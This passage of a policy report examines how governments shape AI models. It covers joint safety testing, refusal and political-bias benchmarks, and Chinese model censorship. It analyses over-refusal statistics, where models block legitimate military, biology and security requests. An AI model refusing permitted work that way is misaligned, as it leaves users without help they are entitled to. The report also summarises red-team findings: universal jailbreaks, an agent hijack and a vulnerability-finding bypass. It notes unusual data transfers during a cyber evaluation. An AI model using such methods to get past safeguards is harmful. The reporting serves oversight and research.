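Protest seems to have achieved more at OpenAI, which added limits on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement within days of a backlash from users and staff at both companies. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported on 8 March that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, had resigned on "principle" over how the company had handled the deal. OpenAI had published the new wording six days earlier, so news of her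 resignation cannot have prompted it.

On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief with the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic against a government department. Their employers competed with Anthropic and were selling to the department.

### Google's exit from the drone contest

On 11 February 2026, before the April letter, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from the $100 million military contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, even though it had already advanced.

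The earlier ethics review and the official reason, a lack of resources, could both explain the withdrawal, since a company is less likely to find staff for a project its own reviewers dislike. If the review was decisive, this is the best recent example of people inside a developer stopping a military product before it was built.

The April letter cannot have caused the withdrawal, but the 2018 protest may have contributed to it. Google began reviewing projects against its AI principles after the Maven dispute, and it kept an ethics review even after removing its pledge on weapons. Any influence the protest had did not extend to Gemini itself, which Google supplied to the Pentagon's classified networks two months after leaving the contest.

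## Joint testing that changed a developer's safeguards

Government testers have had a more visible effect on models than government advisers or directors. In several cases a public body helped find a weakness or build a safeguard, and the developer then changed its product and explained why. Most of these changes made the product more cautious, and they applied to ordinary customers as well as government ones.

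### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic could not easily judge alone whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to assess its answers is secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning its experts tried to get dangerous information out of the model. They worked in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and later tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

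After a year of joint testing, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier with help from the Energy Department's national laboratories. They announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA supplied a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they turned it into the classifier.

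Testing the classifier was difficult because it had to protect both the NNSA's secrets and the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the agency to generate an artificial test set, which contained more than 300 prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

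The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of passing all 80. That error rate would matter a great deal in live use because almost all conversations about nuclear physics are harmless. If Claude had a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of those but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

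When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about the news during a period of conflict in the Middle East. Anthropic caught these errors by then summarising flagged conversations together, which gives more context. The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, but Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rates for live use.

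Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition to its monitoring, so it changed what the company could detect but may not have affected Claude's answers. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA, though it is unclear whether any have.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", according to the institute. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that the classifier has prevented a bomb. But a model could also help by explaining and combining published material, and the NNSA is better placed than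 Anthropic to know which combinations are dangerous. The agency's red-teaming results might show whether Claude could help in this way, but they are not public.

The joint work stopped in March 2026. After Trump banned Anthropic's technology from federal agencies, the NNSA issued "stop-work" orders to the company, according to records cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear whether the work has resumed.

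The orders arose from a dispute over military uses of Claude, but they interrupted work meant to keep the public version from helping with nuclear weapons. They did not necessarily affect the classifier itself, which runs on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic lists the classifier's development among "past projects" with the department, which may mean only that it had been built. But newer models can do more than those the NNSA tested, and without the agency Anthropic would have trouble checking whether the indicators still cover the right subjects.

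### What the testing institutes can see

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models more broadly. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Those agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after public release so that it could assess risks and work on ways to reduce them, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

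Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes prototype safeguards, documents on how the safeguards work, and lists of known weaknesses. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. They also received several versions of the models, from unprotected to fully protected, so they could tell whether a safeguard or the model itself had stopped a request. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers spoke every day.

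Ordinary customers and most academic researchers don't have this access. It makes testing more effective, but developers grant it voluntarily, so a tester who published an embarrassing result against a developer's wishes might get less access to the next model.

Testing powerful models carries its own risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during cybersecurity evaluations that involved OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that the institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour.

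### Fixes in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic published its account of the joint work on 12 September 2025. The institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop users from getting round a model's safeguards, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually. Another was a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic responded to it by restructuring the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

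OpenAI published a similar account the same day. CAISI had found a way past the protections of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user, by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI. The method worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

In these cases the developers' fixes match the testers' findings, which is much better evidence of influence than a policy change made around the time of a contract. Both developers credited the institutes. NIST, which houses CAISI, agreed that the testing had led to "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' own posts for details.

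The developers might have found some of these weaknesses without government help. Anthropic also rewards members of the public for reporting flaws, and an outsider could have found the same ones later. The institutes probably helped the developers make many of the fixes sooner. Anthropic would have been less likely to build the nuclear classifier without the government, because it had no other obvious source for the NNSA's list.

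A fix also needs a second test, which doesn't always happen. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given it to test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that AISI's finding led OpenAI to change its product, but much weaker evidence that the change solved the problem.

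By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Outsiders know of only a few resulting fixes. Other evaluations may have found nothing serious, or CAISI and the developers may have preferred not to publish the results. Developers have a reason to announce weaknesses they have fixed and keep quiet about those they have decided to tolerate, and a testing agency benefits from showing that its work is useful. The published cases therefore probably make the partnerships look more successful than they are.

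### The filter that ended an export ban

Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 under much greater pressure in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users on 12 June.

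Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware describes the fix as a single filter, which CAISI reviewed before the controls were lifted.

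The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the change made the product more restrictive for programmers around the world while adding very little security. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the weakness, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check.

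A White House official, however, told Axios that the government had never wanted this outcome but "our hands were tied". Officials could reasonably worry that a method that unlocked a minor ability might soon be extended to a serious one. Anthropic's own account partly supports caution, because the company says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic might have closed the gap anyway, since it routinely repairs reported jailbreaks. It would have been less likely to accept so many false alarms so quickly if its two newest models had still been on sale. Refusing would have cost it the revenue from both, which was far more than any Pentagon award. This is therefore one of the strongest cases of a government changing a commercial product, and the change reached every Fable 5 user.

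The episode also cast doubt on how voluntary the testing was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

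As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government wider early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research and create teams dedicated to "shared government priorities". The last promise could influence which risks the company works on first, whether or not testers find more flaws.

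### From safety to security

Both institutes have changed their names and their emphasis. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US AI Safety Institute, introduced its agreements by saying safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it a mission that stressed national security, standards and American leadership, according to an update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

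On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of government may take part. The stated purposes include driving "voluntary product improvements" and giving officials a clear picture of international competition in AI.

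The second purpose was not in the 2024 announcement, and it complicates the testers' role. A developer that gives CAISI an unprotected model to check for dangers is also showing the government what the model could do for it. NIST does not say whether military or intelligence agencies may use what they learn this way when deciding what to buy.

Work on safeguards continued after the change of administration. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their fixes in September 2025, after the American institute had been renamed, and the fixes addressed misuse that had also worried the Biden administration. The new remit seems to have narrowed the list of risks more than it changed how testers treat the remaining ones.

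### Risks that get less attention

The institutes concentrate on weapons and cyber-attacks, which makes sense because governments have secret knowledge about both and the possible harm is enormous. But a safeguard against one kind of misuse may do little against another. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that testers took about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, and about ten minutes to get past those on other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' dedicated investment in a small set of risks.

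This doesn't prove that work on biological weapons took resources from anything else, because the other safeguards might have been just as weak without it. Showing that this work made them weaker is much harder than showing that they were weak.

There is some direct evidence that developers move staff between problems. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic transferred people from various teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It did not say which teams lost staff or what work they put off. The transfer came before the export controls, so Anthropic's own worries about hacking may explain it better than government pressure.

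None of the published fixes described here concerns bias, privacy or surveillance. Government testers have little reason to look for some of these problems. An intelligence agency may find it useful if a model readily compiles profiles of private citizens, and a testing body that answers to the same government is unlikely to object. Anthropic separately tests its models on a range of policy topics with outside experts, which could catch some of these problems, but the company decides what those tests cover.

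Governments can also revive work on a neglected subject. The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, so American testers do examine political slant in foreign models.

### The Pentagon's own tests

The Pentagon has disclosed much less about its testing than the institutes have. Soon after the July 2025 awards, a reporter asked the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, how it had checked that the four companies' models were safe to use. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to say more, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

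Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the office could have said, without revealing anything sensitive, that it would work with the companies to understand their tests. He accepted that staff should experiment with the models, but said that operational use requires confidence based on both the companies' results and the government's own.

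Khlaaf said that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to arrange the four contracts, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. She doubted that the commercial models would meet the normal standards for critical military systems. As an example of what can go wrong, she cited Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt.

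The Pentagon argues that a prototype agreement pays for finding out whether something works, so it would be odd to demand full proof first. That is reasonable for an experiment with invented data, but less reassuring if the prototype handles real intelligence. By January 2026, the department's AI strategy listed testing among the obstacles that officials could waive.

Testers who have a model's weights can also do more, because they can study and alter the model directly. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had shared theirs. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions.

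Court records later showed that the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude and that Anthropic responded to its feedback and requests. Pentagon testers could therefore have found a fault in one version and had it fixed in the next, much as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. But the rulings do not describe such a case, and the Pentagon has not published what its testers found, which versions they rejected or what they asked Anthropic to change.

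## Tests of models for refusals and state-favoured answers

Anyone with an account can question a commercial model and count how often it refuses. Researchers have tested models this way on military requests, American politics and subjects the Chinese government restricts.

### Questions from soldiers

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how models respond to military requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* covers 31 public models and three military ones. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and would benefit if ordinary models seemed to refuse too much.

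US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The company asked them for realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model then sorted the flagged answers into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance. The researchers counted blank responses separately because they probably came from filters outside the model.

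DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7% of the questions, the most of any public model. GPT-5 Nano answered only 1.5%. Among other models from developers with Pentagon awards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6%, Grok 4 answered 42.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38% and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. A Pentagon award does not guarantee that a developer's commercial model will answer soldiers' questions.

The results also allow a rough comparison of models released before and after their developers' Pentagon awards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 before its June 2025 award and GPT-5.2 after it, and the newer model refused more of the questions (95.2%, against 87.3%). Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash before its award and Gemini 3 Flash after it, and both models answered 42.4%. If the Pentagon's wishes had influenced the commercial models, the newer ones should have answered more. There is no sign of a large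 effect, though the models differ in many other ways that could hide a small one.

Extra military training did not make one model more willing to answer either. The company built EdgeRunner 20B by fine-tuning OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b on military material. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97% for the original.

A second benchmark, by contrast, found few refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. One question asks when an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians may go ahead. The model that refused most often declined only 1.7% of the questions. The researchers work at Virginia Tech, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the project.

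The two benchmarks rank the models differently. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's questions and none of Virginia Tech's. DeepSeek R1 was the most willing public model in EdgeRunner's test but had the second-highest refusal rate in Virginia Tech's, at 1.3%. EdgeRunner chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Virginia Tech screened its questions to avoid violent content and asked only for a letter from A to C. A soldier's ordinary requests probably fall between these two sets of questions, so neither benchmark gives a good estimate of how often a model would refuse in daily use.

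Some refusals seem to depend on particular words. Scale Labs, part of the company that made Defense Llama, describes a test of how a model responded to requests from people defending computer networks. The model was 2.72 times more likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the user said the work was defensive. It refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an attack but none about analysing logs. Such refusals would also affect a bank's security team, so a developer could have commercial reasons to fix them even if the Pentagon did not ask.

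### What a single refusal rate can hide

Suppose an evaluator gives 100 requests to each of two hypothetical models. Eighty are legitimate, such as a question about treating blast injuries, and the models should refuse the other 20, such as a request for help planning to kill prisoners.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests refused | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Requests rightly refused | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
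| Overall refusal rate | 20% | 20% |

Model A refuses most of the requests it should refuse and very few others. Model B refuses requests it should answer as often as those it should refuse.

If a customer demanded an overall refusal rate of 5% or less, Model B's developer could reach 4% by fixing the 16 needless refusals. Model A's developer would have to fix the model's two needless refusals and also make it comply with 13 requests that it rightly refuses. A contract that required only "minimal refusal rates", like the disputed OpenAI draft, would not distinguish between the two models.

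EdgeRunner's questions cannot reveal this difference, because none of them is meant to be refused. A model that helped with anything, including a massacre, would get a perfect score. FORTRESS, a national security benchmark from Scale Labs, measures both needless refusals and the strength of a model's safeguards.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, tested 19 models on 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled microbe. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse.

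Nine models reliably refused the clearly dangerous prompts in Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Its results page lists their refusal rates on the harmless prompts, which ranged from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6). A model can therefore refuse dangerous biology requests without blocking most ordinary research, at least on this set of questions.

The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for models reached through Anthropic's service. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, and Weidener and colleagues thought the service, rather than the models' weights, was probably responsible. If they are right, a government version without the service's blocking filter could refuse far fewer biology requests even if Anthropic had not retrained the model.

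### Neutrality tests after Trump's order

Within four months of Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI", OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a test of political bias.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It worded a question on each of 100 topics in five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as presenting opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side or refusing without a good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

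In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposing sides. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether each model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Both companies used their own models to grade the test, but Anthropic also checked its results with GPT-5, whose even-handedness grades matched Claude's 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The comparison between developers is also imperfect because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without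 one.

Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models, including in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Score published | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Not stated | 96% |
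| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Not stated | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | No | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | 98.3% |

The scores changed little until Mythos 5.1, when they improved. Anthropic attributed the improvement to fairer treatment of requests to write funny political stories and to persuade the user. The model also refused 2.1% of the political prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. These changes fit what the government asked for, but most customers would like them too.

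The table has no score for a model released before the order. The closest is Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released about two weeks after the order, too soon for it to have had much effect on training. But Anthropic tested the model with a later system prompt, which may have improved its score. Scores are also already around 95%, so models have little room to improve on this test.

Little else connects the scores to the order. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Neither company mentioned the order in its announcement. Anthropic had been training models on traits related to political balance since early 2024 and reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025. The order may have encouraged the companies to publish their work, but they had other reasons to do so.

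### Independent tests of political answers

Outside researchers have mostly found that models still lean left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots' answers to two political quizzes, given in late 2025, with an analysis from 2024. It found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative in response to politics in Washington.

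Grok's change is easier to connect to its owner than to the government. In July 2025 Elon Musk publicly called one of its answers "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and a new version gave a different answer the next day. Even then, Grok moved right on one quiz but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, wrote in Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026) that the Pentagon had not tried to push Grok towards neutrality as a condition of buying it.

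Claude changed in another way. Sonnet 4, released two months before the order, regularly answered the quiz questions, but Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, usually refused to choose a political position. This is the only clear change in a mainstream American model whose timing fits a response to the order. But Anthropic already wanted Claude to avoid giving political opinions, and the order does not call for refusals.

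It is also unclear whether this change made Claude more neutral. Brookings treated such refusals as a safeguard against bias, whereas OpenAI's test counts a political refusal without a good reason as bias. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of prompts, but most of the prompts were requests for work such as essays and analysis, which a model can write without taking a position.

Tests in 2026 found much the same pattern. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 people give 208,152 ratings of answers on 20 American issues. He defined a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of. The usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used longer role-play conversations, seven of eight models leaned left. Grok's average was slightly to the right, but too close to the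 centre to rule out chance.

The Washington Post's test comes closest to repeating an earlier one, since it was based on questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had developed for a 2025 study (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reported an earlier Stanford study that found a left-wing slant in all the major models. These results suggest that the order did not remove the slant, although it may have reduced it in some models.

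The results depend heavily on what researchers ask. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced in a study where six models wrote about 148,000 texts on Swedish politics. But when researchers told a GPT model to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, it picked the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

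Political answers can also change without any new rule. Researchers led by Sarah Cen asked models about the 2024 presidential candidates over time (Fortune, 2025). The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted, possibly because of the news. The government is also applying pressure through means other than its purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). If chatbots become more conservative after that, it will be hard to tell which government action, if any, was responsible.

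### What Chinese models leave out

The effect of China's rules is easier to study because researchers know in advance which subjects the state restricts. They can ask models about those subjects and look for answers that would please the regulator.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They looked for "hard" censorship, such as refusals and error messages, and "soft" censorship, in which a model leaves out or plays down important facts. They found some censorship in models from all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

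A one-sided answer does not prove that a developer restricted the model on purpose. Chinese censors remove many criticisms of the government from the internet, so a model trained mainly on Chinese websites could repeat the official view without its developer intending it. The state would still have influenced the model, but by controlling what people publish rather than by giving orders to developers.

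Researchers first have to rule out general caution, since a model that avoids all politics will also avoid Chinese politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) therefore compares how often models comply with requests involving ordinary political claims and claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points on the China-critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with those (83%) than with the ordinary ones (70%), so its refusals seem to reflect broad caution about politics. But *InfoOps Bench* attributes two Chinese developers' poor results partly to political censorship.

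Comparing a hosted model with a downloadable one can show where a restriction comes from. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's online service by asking it to comment in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics, and on 20 harmless ones for comparison. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Skewed training data cannot produce this error message, so somebody must have built a filter.

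The online filter does not apply to copies of the model that users download and run themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship in the downloadable version of DeepSeek R1, using sets of 30 questions that ordinary people might ask about each sensitive topic. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that R1's censorship appeared in different languages and carried over to other models trained on its answers. These findings suggest that DeepSeek trained the restrictions into the model.

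The type of answer can also help show whether a model was deliberately trained to avoid a topic. A model trained only on the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would probably repeat that account, so deliberate training is the more likely explanation if a model refuses a simple factual question about them. Soft censorship, in which a model answers but omits facts, is harder to interpret because the omission could result from either the training data or a developer's instructions.

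Asking a model the same question in Chinese and English can help detect censorship, but a difference between the answers is weak evidence on its own. If a model favours the Chinese government only in Chinese, the cause could be the Chinese text it learned from. The developer may also have trained the restrictions mainly in Chinese, since that is the language Chinese regulators are most likely to use. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applied Anthropic's scoring rules to several languages, found that models' political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt.

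*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that tends to appear with a particular subject or behaviour. The researchers wrote 30 neutral questions, such as ones about press freedom, to measure how the feature affects answers. This could show how a model produces a slanted answer, but not whether the model learned the feature from ordinary text or from deliberate fine-tuning.

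Comparing two versions of a model from the same developer removes many of the differences between companies. *POW* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the international and domestic versions of Chinese models gave different answers. If the versions share most of their training data, differences in their answers probably come from choices the developer made for each market.

Chinese models refuse more often than other models only on some subjects. Weidener and colleagues found no reliable link between a developer's country and how often its models refused biology prompts, and DeepSeek R1 was unusually willing to answer soldiers' questions. But Weidener and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and Xu in which Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions in Chinese much more often than other models did. The extra refusals appear on subjects that Chinese law restricts. This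 is good evidence that the law causes many of them, and much stronger evidence of government influence on models' answers than anything in the American neutrality tests.

### The comparison that nobody has published

There appears to be no public test that gives the same questions to a government version of a model and its commercial counterpart. Even the US Army War College used commercial versions when its faculty gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok an oral exam on strategy. The exam was not designed to test refusals.

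A useful test would compare two versions of the same release, such as Claude Gov and the commercial Claude from which Anthropic made it. Otherwise, ordinary improvements between releases could look like changes made for the government. The evaluator would also need to use the same settings for both. In EdgeRunner's test, one Grok model answered 58.1% of questions when it replied directly but only 16.6% when it reasoned first.

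The evaluator would then test the models' weights, system prompts and filters separately. If the commercial model behaved like the government version once it had the same system prompt, Anthropic would not have needed retraining to produce the difference. If the difference disappeared when the evaluator turned off the commercial model's filters, those filters would be responsible.

The questions should include several groups:

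- legitimate military requests, such as summarising a captured document
- civilian requests that use similar words, such as a hospital's questions about treating gunshot wounds
- requests that either version should refuse, such as planning an attack on soldiers who have surrendered
- surveillance tasks that differ only in whether the targets are foreigners or Americans
- political questions in matched pairs
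- ordinary tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet, to check for unrelated changes

Military lawyers and independent experts would have to decide in advance which requests a model should refuse. Graders should not know which version of the model produced an answer.

Each group would need a few hundred questions. Suppose the commercial model refuses 20% of legitimate military requests and the government version refuses 10%. With 100 independent questions for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so the result would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 400 for each, the margin would be about 5 points, and the difference would be clear.

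If the government version refused fewer legitimate military requests but just as many unlawful ones, its developer would mostly have removed needless refusals. If it also helped plan the attack on surrendering soldiers, the developer would have removed a protection that the law of war requires. A lower refusal rate for requests involving American surveillance would be especially important for Claude Gov, because the limit on such surveillance is purely contractual.

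This test would miss spillover. To look for it, the evaluator could give the same questions to contractors' commercial models from before and after a contract, and to models from developers without government work over the same period. If only the contractors' models changed, and mainly on military questions, government influence would be a more likely explanation.

CAISI could probably run such a comparison with the access it already has, and the questions need not be classified. It could publish the refusal rates for each group and a few sample questions, and keep the rest private. But it would need the cooperation of the developer and the agency using the model, and both might prefer that the two versions not be compared publicly.

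## Statistical studies of government buying and what firms build

Testing a model cannot show how its developer would have trained it without a government customer. Economists have faced the same problem with other products, and deal with it by comparing many firms. Most of their studies predate today's language models and measure products, patents or research spending rather than model behaviour such as refusals.

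### Police data and facial recognition in China

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether Chinese facial-recognition firms made more commercial software after working for the police. A firm that builds a police system gets access to street video and possibly to labelled photographs. It can train an algorithm on this data and adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to track its customers. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

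The researchers compared only firms that had police contracts, because the police may choose the best firms, which would bias a comparison with firms that had none. They called a firm's first contract "data-rich" if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident, and "data-scarce" if it did not. The first contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

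They then counted the software that each firm registered with the government before and after its contract, and compared the increases. This comparison would cancel out the effects of a national subsidy that helped all the firms equally, and the ordinary benefits of having the police as a customer, such as money and prestige.

Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, a rise of 20.2% on the level before the contract. The margin of error is about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with data-rich contracts also made 2.9 more products for government (51.9%), so the extra government work did not displace commercial work.

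This is good evidence of cause, but it depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same pace if they had received the same amount of data. The two groups' output showed no clear difference in trend before the contracts. The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for such differences. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most.

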